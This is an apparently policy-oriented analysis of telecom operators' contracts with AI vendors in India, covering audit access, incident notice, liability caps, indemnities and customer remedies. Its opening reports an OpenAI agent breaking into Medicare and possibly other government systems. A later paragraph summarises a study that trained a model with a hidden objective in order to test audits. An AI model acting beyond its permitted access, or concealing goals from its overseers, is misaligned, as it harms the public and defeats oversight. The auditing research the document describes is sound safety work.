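Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's November report, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. He also complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’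 for OpenAI* (2026).

Officials did not know about the break-in for about three months, so they could not investigate it or check for related ones. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent had potentially compromised three other government systems. Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, the records of a June incident will be gone by September. CERT-In's directions require companies to keep system logs for 180 days, which would be long enough in a similar Indian case.

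The comparison with telecoms has limits. This was a break-in, not a fault in a product the government had bought, so probably no supply contract required OpenAI to give notice. A telecom operator can ask for a clause requiring notice, but it has the same problem if only the company that built the AI knows something has gone wrong.

OpenAI was not responsible for all the delay. Emails and texts obtained since then show further delays and worries within the government, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, was already slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. It had reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them.

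An operator could easily have the same weakness. A vendor's warning might go to the purchasing manager who signed the contract while that manager is on leave, leaving the engineers on the night shift unaware of it. The notice clause should name a staffed contact point, and the operator should occasionally test it with a mock warning.

### Four kinds of access

After the first warning, an investigator may need documents, logs, a chance to test the system, or the model itself. The investigator can learn different things from each, and vendors resist some of these requests much more than others.

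**Documents** include design descriptions, test reports, release notes and certificates from outside auditors. They can show what the vendor promised, which tests it ran and whether it knew about a limitation before the failure. In the Kolkata example, a release note listing the training data might reveal within minutes that festival nights were missing from it. But documents can be out of date, and a certificate usually covers a company's procedures over a past period, so it can't establish what a model did on a particular night.

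Vendors object that the documents contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses an attacker could use. The usual answers are a confidentiality agreement and a secure reading room, where the customer can read a document without taking a copy. The vendor can also remove the names of its other customers. Reading documents is the cheapest kind of access, so operators should probably ask for it with every system, including low-risk ones.

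**Decision logs** record what a system received, what it did and when, and which version was running. They can show whether the model or an engineer changed a cell's settings, and whether the change came before the calls failed, but they often can't show why the model took one action rather than another. A log also records only what it was designed to record, so one that leaves out the model's inputs may be of little use.

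Logs can be inexpensive to store. A traffic system that makes a decision every five minutes for each of 100,000 cells would produce 28.8 million records a day. At one kilobyte each, six months of records would take up about 5.2 terabytes and fit on a single large hard disk. Full copies of the inputs could take far more space, but the operator could keep them for a shorter time unless an incident occurred.

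Vendors may object that the logs reveal how their product works. On a shared cloud service, the logs may also contain other customers' data. Often the best solution is for the operator to store the logs itself as the system runs, so it doesn't have to ask for them after a failure. If only the vendor can keep them, the contract should set a minimum storage period and let the operator stop deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

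**Testing the running system** means giving it chosen inputs and observing the results. Researchers call this black-box access because the operator doesn't need to see inside the model. Such testing is a good way to measure error rates and reproduce a known failure. For example, the operator could replay the festival traffic and see whether the model again moves capacity out of central Kolkata.

Such tests are less reliable for finding a rare fault that nobody has thought of. If a failure depends on one particular combination of 20 yes-or-no conditions, ten thousand different tests would cover less than 1% of the more than one million possible combinations. If the model has changed since the incident, testing the current version could also give a misleadingly good result, so the vendor should keep old versions in a form that the operator can run.

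Vendors worry that heavy testing will slow the service for other customers or help a rival copy the model. Testing on a separate copy avoids the slowdown, and limiting the number and purpose of tests reduces the risk of copying. Some standard software terms forbid customers from publishing test results or studying how a product works. An operator should make sure such terms do not stop it from investigating an incident or sending its findings to TRAI.

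The most extensive form of access lets auditors inspect the model and its training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system may miss important problems. With access to the model's internal calculations, they can search for failures more efficiently and trace some of the causes. The paper also recommends access to training data, code and the developer's own test results, which can help even when nobody can fully interpret the model.

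A 2025 experiment at Anthropic gives some support to this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One unsuccessful team is weak evidence, and a model that predicts mobile traffic is much simpler than a language model. But when missing training data causes a fault, checking the data is plainly easier than guessing from the results.

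Vendors also have the most reason to refuse this access. The model may be their most valuable asset, and its training data may include call records from other operators. An independent auditor can inspect both on the vendor's premises and tell the operator only what it needs to know. Both sides should agree on the auditor, because a vendor that chooses and pays its own auditor can influence the result.

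In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Britain where security-cleared staff examined the source code of its telecom equipment. A board chaired by a senior British security official later oversaw the work. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had inspected matched the software running in British networks. An AI auditor could have the same trouble, so the vendor should provide a digital fingerprint that identifies the exact model in use.

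Under **escrow**, a neutral company holds a copy of the software and releases it in agreed circumstances, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. For AI, the escrow company could keep each version of a model so that an auditor could run the one involved in an incident. The deposit would also need to include the supporting software and settings, and someone would have to check that the deposited copy worked.

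In 2010 the Indian government told telecom operators to make equipment vendors place source code in escrow. Foreign vendors and their governments objected, and revised licence terms dropped the requirement in May 2011. The new terms instead required operators to obtain the right, for themselves and the government, to inspect a vendor's hardware, software and factories. TRAI could cite this inspection right as a precedent for mandatory audit terms. But the right concerns security threats and applies while the vendor is supplying equipment, so it is a poor fit for an AI model that changes every month for years afterwards.

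### Two models from finance

Banks have the same difficulty with vendors as telecom operators do, and banking regulators have dealt with it in more detail. The Reserve Bank of India issued directions on outsourced IT in April 2023, before reorganising its rulebook in 2025. Those directions keep a bank responsible for work it outsources and require its contracts for important IT services to include particular rights. Press accounts of TRAI's draft mention no similar contract requirement.

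A bank has to secure access to the vendor's relevant data, records, logs and premises. It must be able to audit the vendor and its subcontractors, using its own staff or an outside auditor, and the contract must recognise the Reserve Bank's right to inspect them. The vendor has to report cyber incidents to the bank without undue delay. Banks that share a vendor may carry out a joint audit, and a bank may sometimes rely on a recognised certificate, though it remains responsible if the certificate proves inadequate.

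TRAI could not copy these directions unchanged, because their definition of outsourcing excludes much of what operators buy, including equipment, licensed software and vendors' upgrades to that software. Similar wording would cover a company that runs an operator's network, but it might not cover the AI feature inside a base station. TRAI would do better to apply audit terms to any vendor-supplied AI above a certain level of risk, however the operator buys it.

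DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies in the European Union since January 2025, has a broader definition that covers digital services in general, including technical support that a hardware maker provides through software updates. All contracts must include some basic terms, such as the vendor's help during an incident, at no extra charge or at a price agreed in advance. A similar term would help a telecom operator whose vendor wanted to negotiate a consultancy fee during an outage.

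The terms are stricter for services that support critical or important functions. The vendor must give notice of developments that could seriously affect its service, and accept inspections and audits by the customer, an auditor the customer appoints, and the regulator. If an audit could affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. The detailed rules also allow pooled audits, in which several customers audit a shared vendor together.

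DORA also lets European regulators supervise the most important technology vendors directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services. Regulators can demand information from these vendors, inspect them and recommend changes. If a vendor refuses to cooperate with an information request or inspection, regulators can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

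The recommendations are not binding, and a vendor can decline to follow one if it explains why. As a last resort, however, a national regulator can require financial companies to suspend or end their use of the vendor's service. Direct supervision is too new to show whether it prevents failures, but it lets the regulator question a vendor without going through dozens of its customers.

### What would help a small operator

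Mandatory contract terms would probably be the most useful thing to borrow, because they would partly offset a small operator's weak bargaining power. If every Indian operator had to obtain the same audit and notice terms, a large cloud provider could write them once and offer them to everyone. This has happened in Europe, where large cloud providers now offer financial customers standard contract additions for DORA.

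A vendor might refuse to accept audit terms. A large equipment maker is unlikely to give up the Indian market over an audit clause, but a foreign AI start-up with three small Indian customers might. The operators would then have to find another supplier, even if its product was worse. TRAI could reduce this risk by requiring full audit terms only for high-risk systems, and accepting documents and prompt notice for the rest. The requirement would also need a binding legal basis, since a vendor has little reason to change its contracts for guidelines that its customers can ignore.

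A right to audit is of little use to an operator that can't afford an audit. Suppose an independent audit of a chatbot and its underlying model costs ₹40 lakh (4 million rupees). A broadband company with annual revenue of ₹12 crore would spend more than 3% of it on the audit. If 20 such companies share the audit, each pays ₹2 lakh, or less than 0.2% of its revenue. The vendor also benefits because it deals with one team of auditors instead of 20.

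A pooled audit can examine only what the companies have in common, so it won't show that one of them has given its chatbot an old tariff sheet. The companies may be competitors, so the auditor should report on the common model to all of them but keep each company's settings and customer data separate. COAI, the operators' association, could organise such audits for its members, but many small internet providers would need their own association to do it.

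Direct supervision would do the most for small operators, because the regulator would not depend on their bargaining power. But it would require powers over vendors that TRAI does not have, and engineers who can question a company like Ericsson about its own models. India could start with the few suppliers whose failure would affect several networks. Even then, the government would probably need years to write the rules and hire the staff.

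Prompt notice would be easier to achieve. Raju and Ravindran suggest that contracts define each company's role in an incident and that every stage of reporting have a clear timeline. They also want regulators to develop legislation requiring AI providers to disclose risks and incidents. A vendor can send the same warning to all its customers in a few minutes without giving away its model or anyone's data. A small company doesn't need an AI expert to act on the warning, since it may be able to respond by switching off the chatbot and putting its own staff back on the phones.

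## How contracts divide the loss between operator and vendor

The draft guidelines would make the operator accountable to TRAI for failures of vendor-supplied AI, but EconoTimes reports no rule on how the operator and vendor should share the cost. Their contract would therefore determine who bears the loss. The operator could recover all of it from the vendor or almost none, and would be equally accountable to TRAI either way.

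Where a contract includes little on how to divide a loss, general contract law applies. Under section 73 of *The Indian Contract Act, 1872* (India Code), a company that suffers from a breach of contract can claim for loss that arises naturally from the breach and for loss that both sides knew, when they made the contract, was likely to follow. It cannot claim for "remote and indirect" loss.

In the Act's examples, whether a supplier must cover what its customer owes a third party depends on what the supplier knew. A builder who knows that the owner has already let a house must cover the compensation the owner pays the tenant if the house falls down. But a manufacturer that delivers a machine late does not have to cover what its customer owes a third party if nobody had told it about that third party. An operator should therefore state in the contract which banks and hospitals rely on its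 network, and roughly what it would owe them after an outage. These rules may not apply if the contract is governed by another country's law, which foreign vendors often choose.

### Six terms, and a failure without a defect

AI can cause a loss even when nobody can identify a fault. For example, thousands of workers might move to Surat for seasonal jobs, buy new SIM cards and start calling home. An operator's fraud filter might then block many of them because their calls resemble a fraudster's. This could happen even if the software had no bug and its overall accuracy matched what the vendor advertised.

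A warranty is a promise that something about the product is true. Software vendors commonly warrant that a product works as its documentation describes, and this filter does. The vendor has broken no promise, so the operator cannot claim compensation under section 73. A more useful warranty would limit errors, for example by promising that the filter blocks no more than one honest number in 10,000 each month. Even that might not protect the workers in Surat, because on a network with 100 million honest numbers it would allow 10,000 wrong blocks a month, all of which could be in one city. The operator would need a limit for each region and an agreed way to decide which blocked customers were honest.

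Service-level credits reduce the vendor's fee when the service misses a target. The target is usually uptime, and the filter ran without interruption all month, so the operator gets no credit. The operator could add targets for wrong blocks and for the time the vendor takes to correct them. It should also check whether the contract makes credits its only remedy, because credits are usually a small fraction of the fee.

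Companies can instead agree in advance on a sum for each breach. Under Section 74, a court awards reasonable compensation up to that sum. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* notes that Indian courts have narrowed what a claimant can collect this way. In *Kailash Nath Associates v DDA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a party that has lost nothing cannot collect the agreed sum, but that a genuine advance estimate can stand where the loss is hard to prove. An agreed sum would suit damage to an operator's reputation, which is real but hard to measure afterwards.

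An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses, and it can apply even if the vendor has broken no other promise. That makes it the best of the six terms for the Surat case, provided its wording covers the filter's decisions. Section 124 defines an indemnity as covering loss from the conduct of the vendor "or by the conduct of any other person". A model is not a person, so a vendor might argue that nobody's conduct caused the loss. The Bombay High Court weakened that argument in 1942 when it held that the Act's sections on indemnity are not exhaustive. The contract can avoid the argument by covering "loss arising from the system's outputs".

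Section 125 lets the holder of an indemnity recover damages it has to pay in a lawsuit, its legal costs, and settlements that were prudent and did not go against the vendor's instructions. It does not cover goodwill credits that an operator chooses to give its customers, so the operator can recover these from the vendor only if the contract provides for it.

The liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, usually to a multiple of the fees. The parties also have to decide whether the cap covers the indemnities. India has no general statute that tests whether a cap between two businesses is fair, and its courts have enforced very low caps. In *Bharathi Knitting Company v DHL* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld a courier's limit of $100, although the customer said late delivery had cost it far more.

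Many contracts exclude "indirect or consequential" loss. According to the law firm CMS, Indian law generally puts losses from business interruption, lost future profits and reputational harm in the second category in section 73 of the Indian Contract Act, the losses that both sides could foresee. A vendor will say that the exclusion covers that whole category, while the operator will say that it covers only the remote losses for which the Act already denies compensation. They can avoid this dispute by listing in the contract the losses that count as direct, such as customer credits, claims from business customers and the cost of an investigation.

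### A 25-hour outage: an invented example

All the companies and figures in this example are invented. A vendor supplies an operator with traffic management software for ₹12 crore a year. One night its update puts part of the network out of service for 25 hours. The operator loses ₹36 crore:

- ₹14 crore in credits, at ₹7 each for 20 million customers
- ₹15 crore in payments to business customers
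- ₹5 crore in repairs
- ₹2 crore for a regulatory penalty

The table shows how different contracts could divide the loss from the same outage. From the third row on, each contract keeps the terms in the row above and adds one more.

| Contract terms | Operator recovers | Operator bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fee | At most ₹12 crore | At least ₹24 crore |
| Cap of three times the fee, with every loss covered | ₹36 crore | Nothing |
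| The operator cannot pass on the penalty | ₹34 crore | ₹2 crore |
| Recovery falls by 25% for the operator's own fault | ₹25.5 crore | ₹10.5 crore |
| Payments to business customers count as indirect loss | ₹14.25 crore | ₹21.75 crore |

In the last row, the cap is ₹36 crore, but the operator recovers well under half of that. A negotiator who wins a higher cap but accepts a broad exclusion of indirect loss gains much less than it seems. The operator would recover even less if service credits were the only remedy, because a credit of 10% of the monthly fee would be ₹10 lakh, or less than 0.3% of the loss.

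Small differences in wording can also change the payout by crores of rupees. Many caps are based on fees "paid in the preceding twelve months". If the outage came three months into the contract and the operator paid monthly, the cap would be ₹3 crore rather than ₹12 crore. The payout also depends on whether the contract applies a 25% cut before or after the one-year cap. Cutting the ₹34 crore claim first leaves ₹25.5 crore, so the operator still collects the full ₹12 crore. If the cut comes after the cap, the operator collects ₹9 crore.

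The 25% cut needs its own clause because section 73 has no formula for sharing blame. The section does take account of what the operator could have done to limit the damage. If the operator's engineers could have restored the old version after six hours but waited for the vendor, the vendor will refuse to pay for the remaining nineteen hours. Section 67 also excuses the vendor for a failure if the operator caused it by refusing reasonable access to make a repair. An operator may have good security reasons for cutting off a vendor's login during an incident, but it should record them.

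Raising the liability cap from one year's fee to three exposes the vendor to up to ₹24 crore more. If an outage costly enough to reach the higher cap had a 2% chance each year, the extra exposure would cost the vendor ₹48 lakh a year on average, or 4% of the fee. The vendor would probably raise its fee by more than that, because one bad update can hit several customers on the same night.

### Can the operator pass on a penalty?

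The ₹2 crore penalty is the most uncertain part of the claim. Section 23 makes an agreement void if it would defeat the provisions of a law, or if a court considers it against public policy. The vendor could argue that a penalty is meant to make the operator careful and can't do so if someone else pays. The operator would answer that the clause puts the pressure to be careful on the company that made the mistake.

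Indian courts do not appear to have settled whether a telecom operator can recover a penalty from its vendor. English judgments, which Indian courts may consider but need not follow, suggest that recovery depends on whether the claimant was itself at fault. In *Osman v J Ralph Moss* (1970), a driver fined for driving uninsured recovered the fine from the broker whose negligence had left him without cover. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), a supermarket chain could not recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees allegedly involved, because the court treated the liability as personal to the company.

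An operator penalised for a vendor's hidden error would resemble the driver, while one penalised for concealing an incident from TRAI would resemble the supermarket and should not expect to recover anything. A penalty for a late report falls between the two if the vendor caused the delay by warning the operator late.

A penalty that allows a defence of reasonable care is the kind most likely to survive a legal challenge. But an operator that has to pay one has failed to prove that it took care, so it will struggle to present itself as the innocent party when it tries to pass the loss on to its vendor. A penalty imposed regardless of fault would be easier to pass on, but the courts would be more likely to strike it down. Operators should therefore probably budget for paying most penalties themselves.

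Operators should still ask for a clause covering penalties, but keep it separate from the rest of the indemnity. Under section 24, one unlawful part of a single bargain can make the whole agreement void. In the Act's example, a man is promised one salary to supervise both a legal indigo business and an illegal trade, and the whole agreement is void. A vendor could argue the same about a single promise to pay "all losses and penalties". A separate clause gives the operator a much better chance of keeping its ₹34 crore claim if a court rejects the ₹2 crore one.

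An operator can shift the cost of dealing with the regulator to the vendor more easily than it can shift the penalty. National Law Review advises customers to get the vendor to commit to supporting them in regulatory proceedings about the vendor's AI. The operator could also ask the vendor to pay for the experts who trace the cause of a failure.

TRAI could remove some of the doubt by saying whether it objects to these clauses. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expressly forbids the firms it regulates from insuring themselves against its fines. Operators would prefer that the penalty be imposed directly on someone else. In its April comments on the spam rules, COAI (2026) asked TRAI to make the businesses and telemarketers behind unwanted calls responsible for violations. It also wanted the government to license the companies that deliver the messages, and to set financial requirements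 high enough that only "serious players" could enter. The same arrangement for AI vendors would make pass-on clauses unnecessary, but TRAI lacks the powers over vendors that it would require.

### O2's claim against Ericsson

The O2 outage of December 2018, which began when a certificate expired in Ericsson's software, led to a rare public example of an operator seeking money from a network vendor. The software failed at 4:30 a.m. on 6 December, and O2 finished restoring service at 3:12 the next morning. O2 had 25 million direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), the decision on the case by the British regulator Ofcom. Another seven million people used Sky Mobile, Tesco Mobile and giffgaff, which ran on the same network, according to TechRadar's *O2 to seek compensation from Ericsson over UK outage*.

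NotLtd's *O2 offers compensation over day-long network outage* reports that O2 offered pay-as-you-go customers 10% extra on a top-up in the new year, in addition to the two days' credit for monthly subscribers. O2 told business customers to discuss compensation with their account managers. The compensation agreed in those private negotiations is hard to estimate from outside, and it is the largest single loss in the invented example.

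O2 then sought compensation from Ericsson. ITPro's *O2 outage* put the expected claim in the tens of millions of pounds, while Techzine's *O2 claims huge damages from Ericsson for network problems* cited a Telegraph report of about £100 million. Two days' credit on a £20 monthly plan is about £1.30, so even if all 25 million customers had received it, the cost would have been roughly £33 million. A £100 million claim would have had to cover much more than these credits, such as payments to business customers and the partner networks.

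Neither company appears to have published a settlement figure. The press reports describe what O2 wanted in the first week but contain no reliable information about the outcome. Large suppliers and their customers may also settle such claims with discounts on future orders, which outsiders rarely see.

Ofcom investigated O2 and found no breach, so O2 had no penalty to pass on to Ericsson. O2's contract with Ericsson set conditions for testing and accepting the software, and Ofcom considered O2's testing processes robust. Ericsson had never told O2 that it had written the certificate permanently into the code. Ofcom concluded that further precautions would not have been technically or commercially feasible before the outage.

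Ofcom still held to its guidance that a network provider "cannot contract out of its statutory obligations". O2 was accountable for software it had not written, but the care it had taken was a complete defence. TRAI's rule, on its more reasonable reading, would work the same way. Apart from any role in recovering money, the contract also helped O2 as part of the evidence that it had controlled its supplier. An Indian operator that negotiates testing and acceptance terms might therefore benefit from them in proceedings before TRAI, even if a low liability cap makes them nearly worthless in court.

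Operators would find the same defence harder to use a second time. After the outage, Ofcom told operators to ask suppliers for specific assurances about certificates, and to be able to show that they had asked. If a traffic model fails one year because its training data left out festivals, every operator will be expected to ask its vendors about festivals the following year.

The fault also disrupted networks in 11 countries, according to Telecoms Tech News (2018), so Ericsson faced several angry customers at once. If ten operators each had the hypothetical ₹36 crore loss, a vendor without a liability cap would owe ₹360 crore for a single mistake. Vendors need some cap, even if one year's fee is often too low.

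### What AI vendors offer in 2025 and 2026

Published evidence on these contracts shows where negotiations usually start. Most of it is American and concerns office software, so it is only a rough guide to the terms an Indian operator can get from an equipment maker.

Common Paper, a company that provides standard contracts, reports that 99% of the online software agreements in its 2026 data set the cap as a multiple of fees, and that 96% set it at one times fees. Caps of half the fees fell from 7% of agreements in 2024 to 2.5% in 2026, which suggests customers have gained a little bargaining power. An operator's request for three times the fee would be unusual in that market, though large telecom contracts are negotiated individually and may differ a great deal.

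AI vendors seem to promise less about performance than other software companies. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* describes a study in which only 17% of AI contracts warranted that the product would comply with its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for other online software. It also argues that fixed liability caps suit AI poorly, and that liability should vary with how much control the AI has and what the customer contributes. For an operator, that could mean a low cap for a chatbot that explains tariffs and a high one for a model that changes the network by itself.

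The website State of AI reports that, in March 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims as a standard term. It attributes these figures to Stanford's CodeX centre and the contract data company TermScout. Because this summary is second-hand, the exact percentages deserve some caution. An intellectual property indemnity would not help the customers in Surat or anyone who lost service in the outage.

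Operators most need an indemnity for biased or inaccurate outputs, but National Law Review warns that a vendor may refuse to give one. It suggests using the refusal to negotiate duties to detect bias or to have a person review decisions. This is a sensible trade because the operator can point to a clear breach if, for example, the vendor promises to check each week whether the fraud filter treats new customers unfairly and then doesn't.

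*The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, an article by the American law firm Honigman, describes vendors' terms as heavily one-sided. It says that most agreements cap total liability, including indemnities, at 12 months of fees, and that vendors use waivers of consequential loss to exclude regulatory penalties and lost profits. It advises customers to remove third-party claims from those waivers. In the invented example, that one change could let the operator claim back the ₹15 crore paid to business customers.

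### Insurance behind the promise

An indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay, and a small vendor may depend on its insurer to pay it. Honigman reports that insurers are starting to withdraw cover for AI risks. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for 2026 general liability policies. Several large insurers have adopted these or similar terms.

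The exclusions matter less in an outage than their publicity suggests, because they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, while most outage losses are purely financial. Honigman says the definition includes nearly any system that can produce text, images, audio, video or code. A chatbot meets that definition, but a model that only adjusts radio settings may not. The exclusions could matter more if a chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice in an emergency.

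The more relevant policy is technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers a vendor when its product or service causes a customer financial loss. According to Honigman, these policies often exclude losses from false AI outputs. The operator's own insurance may not cover such losses either, since cyber policies focus on data breaches and network security rather than poor AI performance. Early reports cited in the article found that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025 and that policies fully covered only about half of those losses.

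Honigman, a law firm that advises on contracts, has some interest in making the insurance gap look large, and Indian policies may use different wording. The firm also notes that specialised AI cover is starting to appear. But its advice applies anywhere. An operator should read the exclusions in the vendor's policy as well as getting a certificate of insurance, because being named on the policy does not protect the operator against a loss that the policy excludes.

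### Who can get which terms

A large operator buying from a global vendor has the best chance of a balanced contract. Jio or Airtel can ask for a liability cap of several years' fees, and the vendor has the money to pay a claim. The vendor's main worry is that all the other operators may soon ask for the same terms. The two companies also expect to work together for years, so they have good reason to settle quietly after a failure. For the same reason, the operator may be reluctant to press its claim, particularly if it is waiting for the vendor to deliver new equipment.

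A global vendor's standard terms may let a small operator recover almost nothing. For example, a broadband company might pay ₹6 lakh a year for a chatbot under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at one year's fee. If the chatbot wrongly promises a ₹500 refund to each of 4,000 customers and the company honours the promise, it loses ₹20 lakh and bears at least ₹14 lakh of that itself. A technical control that stops the chatbot from offering refunds without a person's approval is the company's best protection, and will save it more than any clause it could realistically negotiate.

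A start-up selling to a large operator has the opposite problem. The operator may insist on unlimited liability, and the start-up may sign because it needs the customer. But if the start-up has only ₹5 crore and causes the ₹36 crore outage, the operator will recover ₹5 crore at most and probably put its supplier out of business. A liability cap low enough for the start-up to insure would be better for both.

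The start-up may also have little control over the part that fails. EPIC Brokers (2026), an insurance broker, points out that many AI vendors build their products on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the start-up pays its model provider ₹40 lakh a year and the provider's liability is capped at one year's fees, the start-up can recover no more than ₹40 lakh for a fault in the model, however much it has promised the operator. Before accepting a large indemnity from a start-up, the operator should ask what the start-up's own suppliers have promised it.

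When a small operator buys from a start-up, the terms may be fair but of little use, because neither company could absorb a serious loss. The operator could limit the damage by keeping the system's reach small until it has a track record. It could also pay part of the fee in arrears, so it has some money to withhold without suing. Larger buyers can ask for a bank guarantee or a guarantee of the vendor's obligations from its parent company.

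### Contracts already signed

Final guidelines from TRAI would not change existing contracts. Under section 62 of the Contract Act, both sides have to agree to alter a contract. An operator in the second year of a five-year deal could therefore become accountable for the vendor's AI while the old liability cap and exclusions stayed in place for three more years.

Some contracts require the vendor to comply with the law, or let either side reopen the terms when the law changes. Whether such a clause helps depends on how it defines law. A vendor could reasonably say that non-binding guidelines from TRAI do not count as law. A TRAI regulation or a new condition in the operator's authorisation would be much harder to dismiss, although the vendor could still argue that it binds only the operator.

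Operators may also struggle to recover penalties under older contracts, because compensation under Section 73 depends partly on what the parties knew when they made the contract. A vendor that signed in 2023 can say it had no reason to expect penalties for AI incidents. A vendor that signs after 30 October 2026 will find that harder to argue, especially if the contract mentions the draft. Operators signing now could also include a clause that reopens the terms on audits, notice and liability once TRAI issues its final text.

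For the rest, the operator has to wait until the vendor wants something, such as a renewal, a larger order, or permission to add an AI feature to equipment that had none when the operator bought it. Since a new AI feature would create new duties for the operator, the operator can fairly ask for better terms in return.

An operator that gets new terms should check whether anyone has guaranteed the vendor's obligations. Under section 133, changing the main contract without the guarantor's consent releases the guarantor from liability for later transactions. For example, if the vendor's parent company is the guarantor, an operator that negotiates a higher liability cap without the parent's consent could lose the guarantee that would have covered the vendor's liability.

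## Claims by customers and the vendor's own legal exposure

TRAI's draft does not appear to give customers any right to compensation, so a customer seeking it would have to rely on other law. According to Free Press Journal, each operator's AI policy would have to cover consumer grievances. But neither that report nor EconoTimes' account of the database of AI-related harm mentions a payment, a deadline for correcting mistakes or a right to human review.

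Many customers seem to want more than this. Patrika, a Hindi newspaper, reported in December 2026 that 74% of respondents to a survey by the polling platform LocalCircles wanted a person to review every AI decision that harmed a customer, with a right of appeal. Another 18% wanted human involvement at least in serious decisions such as cutting off service. The survey drew more than 88,000 responses, but people who volunteer their opinions may feel more strongly than other phone users.

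Two hypothetical cases involving vendor-supplied AI show what existing law covers. In Surat, a fraud filter wrongly blocks a tailor's number for six days, and she loses orders. In Pune, a chatbot tells a man that his plan includes data in Dubai, and he comes home to a ₹6,000 roaming bill.

### The operator's complaint process

Both customers would start with the operator's complaint centre and could then appeal to an appellate authority, which the operator also runs. TRAI tightened the rules for this process on 2 November 2026. Complaint centres must now be available round the clock, and customers can file complaints and appeals through the operator's app, according to Prokerala's *TRAI revamps telecom complaint redressal system with enhanced customer support, stricter oversight* (2026). The rules cover internet providers with more than 10,000 subscribers.

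Complaint centres may use AI agents with "appropriate human oversight", so a customer complaining about a chatbot might have to do so through another AI agent. But human support must be available for 16 hours a day, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI mandates AI-led complaint centres, 16-hour human support* (2026).

Press reports differ on what a new 15-day limit for appeals covers. Amar Ujala's *ट्राई ने बदले शिकायत निवारण के नियम* (2026) describes it as the time a customer has to file an appeal, down from 30 days. Patrika's November 2026 report on the rules describes it as the time the operator has to decide the appeal. A cautious customer would appeal within 15 days.

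An operator that mishandles complaints faces a penalty of up to ₹20 lakh per quarter in each service area, according to Business Standard's *Trai tightens telecom complaint redressal rules, caps fines at ₹20 lakh* (2026). The penalty gives the operator a reason to answer complaints properly, but the customer does not receive the money.

This process works fairly well for the roaming bill, because an employee can read the chat transcript and cancel the charge. It works less well for the tailor, because the employee who takes her call may see only a fraud score and have neither an explanation from the vendor nor the authority to override it.

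Customers whose numbers AI flags as spam could lose service under binding rules that TRAI issued in September 2026. As TRAI had proposed in March, operators must act against such numbers without waiting for complaints. They must also share likely spam numbers with one another, according to Deccan Chronicle's *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Rules, Brings AI-based Detection, Automated Calls Under Framework* (2026). Rakshit Kumar reports in *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints* that operators must act if AI flags five or more numbers linked to one sender within 10 days. They block outgoing service on all the sender's connections for 15 days the first time and disconnect them for a year if it happens again.

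As reported, the threshold would protect most people with a single SIM card, but a clinic that makes appointment reminder calls from six lines could reach it. Kumar mentions no appeal. The clinic's operator could also argue that TRAI's regulations required the block, a defence unavailable to an operator whose own fraud filter made the mistake.

### Credits for long outages

When a district-wide outage lasts long enough to trigger compensation under TRAI's 2024 quality-of-service regulations, postpaid customers get a rebate and prepaid customers get extra days on their plan. An outage of more than 12 hours in a calendar day counts as a full day. On a 28-day plan that costs ₹280, each day is worth ₹10.

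Customers do not have to prove that AI or a vendor caused the outage, but they get nothing for an outage shorter than 24 hours. The tailor and the man in Pune would not qualify, because the network was working.

### Consumer commissions

Both could take the operator to a consumer commission, a tribunal for disputes between consumers and businesses. The Supreme Court confirmed this route for telecom customers in *Vodafone Idea Cellular v Ajay Kumar Agarwal* (2022). Agarwal's monthly bill averaged about ₹555 until Vodafone charged him more than ₹24,000 for one month. Vodafone argued that the Telegraph Act sent billing disputes to arbitration, which the Supreme Court had accepted in a 2009 case. This time the court held that the Act did not take away a customer's right to go to a consumer forum. It did not decide whether the bill was correct.

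Under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019, customers can file a claim with the consumer commission where they live, and they pay no filing fee if the service cost them ₹5 lakh or less. The commission can award compensation for a "deficiency" in service, which includes negligence that causes a loss. It can also order the operator to restore a customer's number while the case continues.

The commission's power to demand documents could make the draft's databases useful to customers. For example, the records might show that the same filter had wrongly blocked 300 other people in Surat that week. The tailor could hardly discover this herself, and it would make her block look much less like an isolated mistake.

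She would still have to show that the operator's service was inadequate. The operator could argue that even a good filter blocks a few honest customers, so her better argument is probably that the operator took six days to correct the mistake. She would also need order books or messages to prove her losses. Six days at ₹1,500 a day would make her claim worth ₹9,000, and a case that should take a few months can take years.

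A customer who uses her phone for work may also have trouble claiming as a consumer. The Act excludes people who buy a service for a commercial purpose, and its exception for self-employed people mentions only goods. A tailor who uses her phone mainly for personal calls should still count as a consumer, but a courier company with 40 SIM cards probably would not, and would have to sue under its contract in an ordinary civil court.

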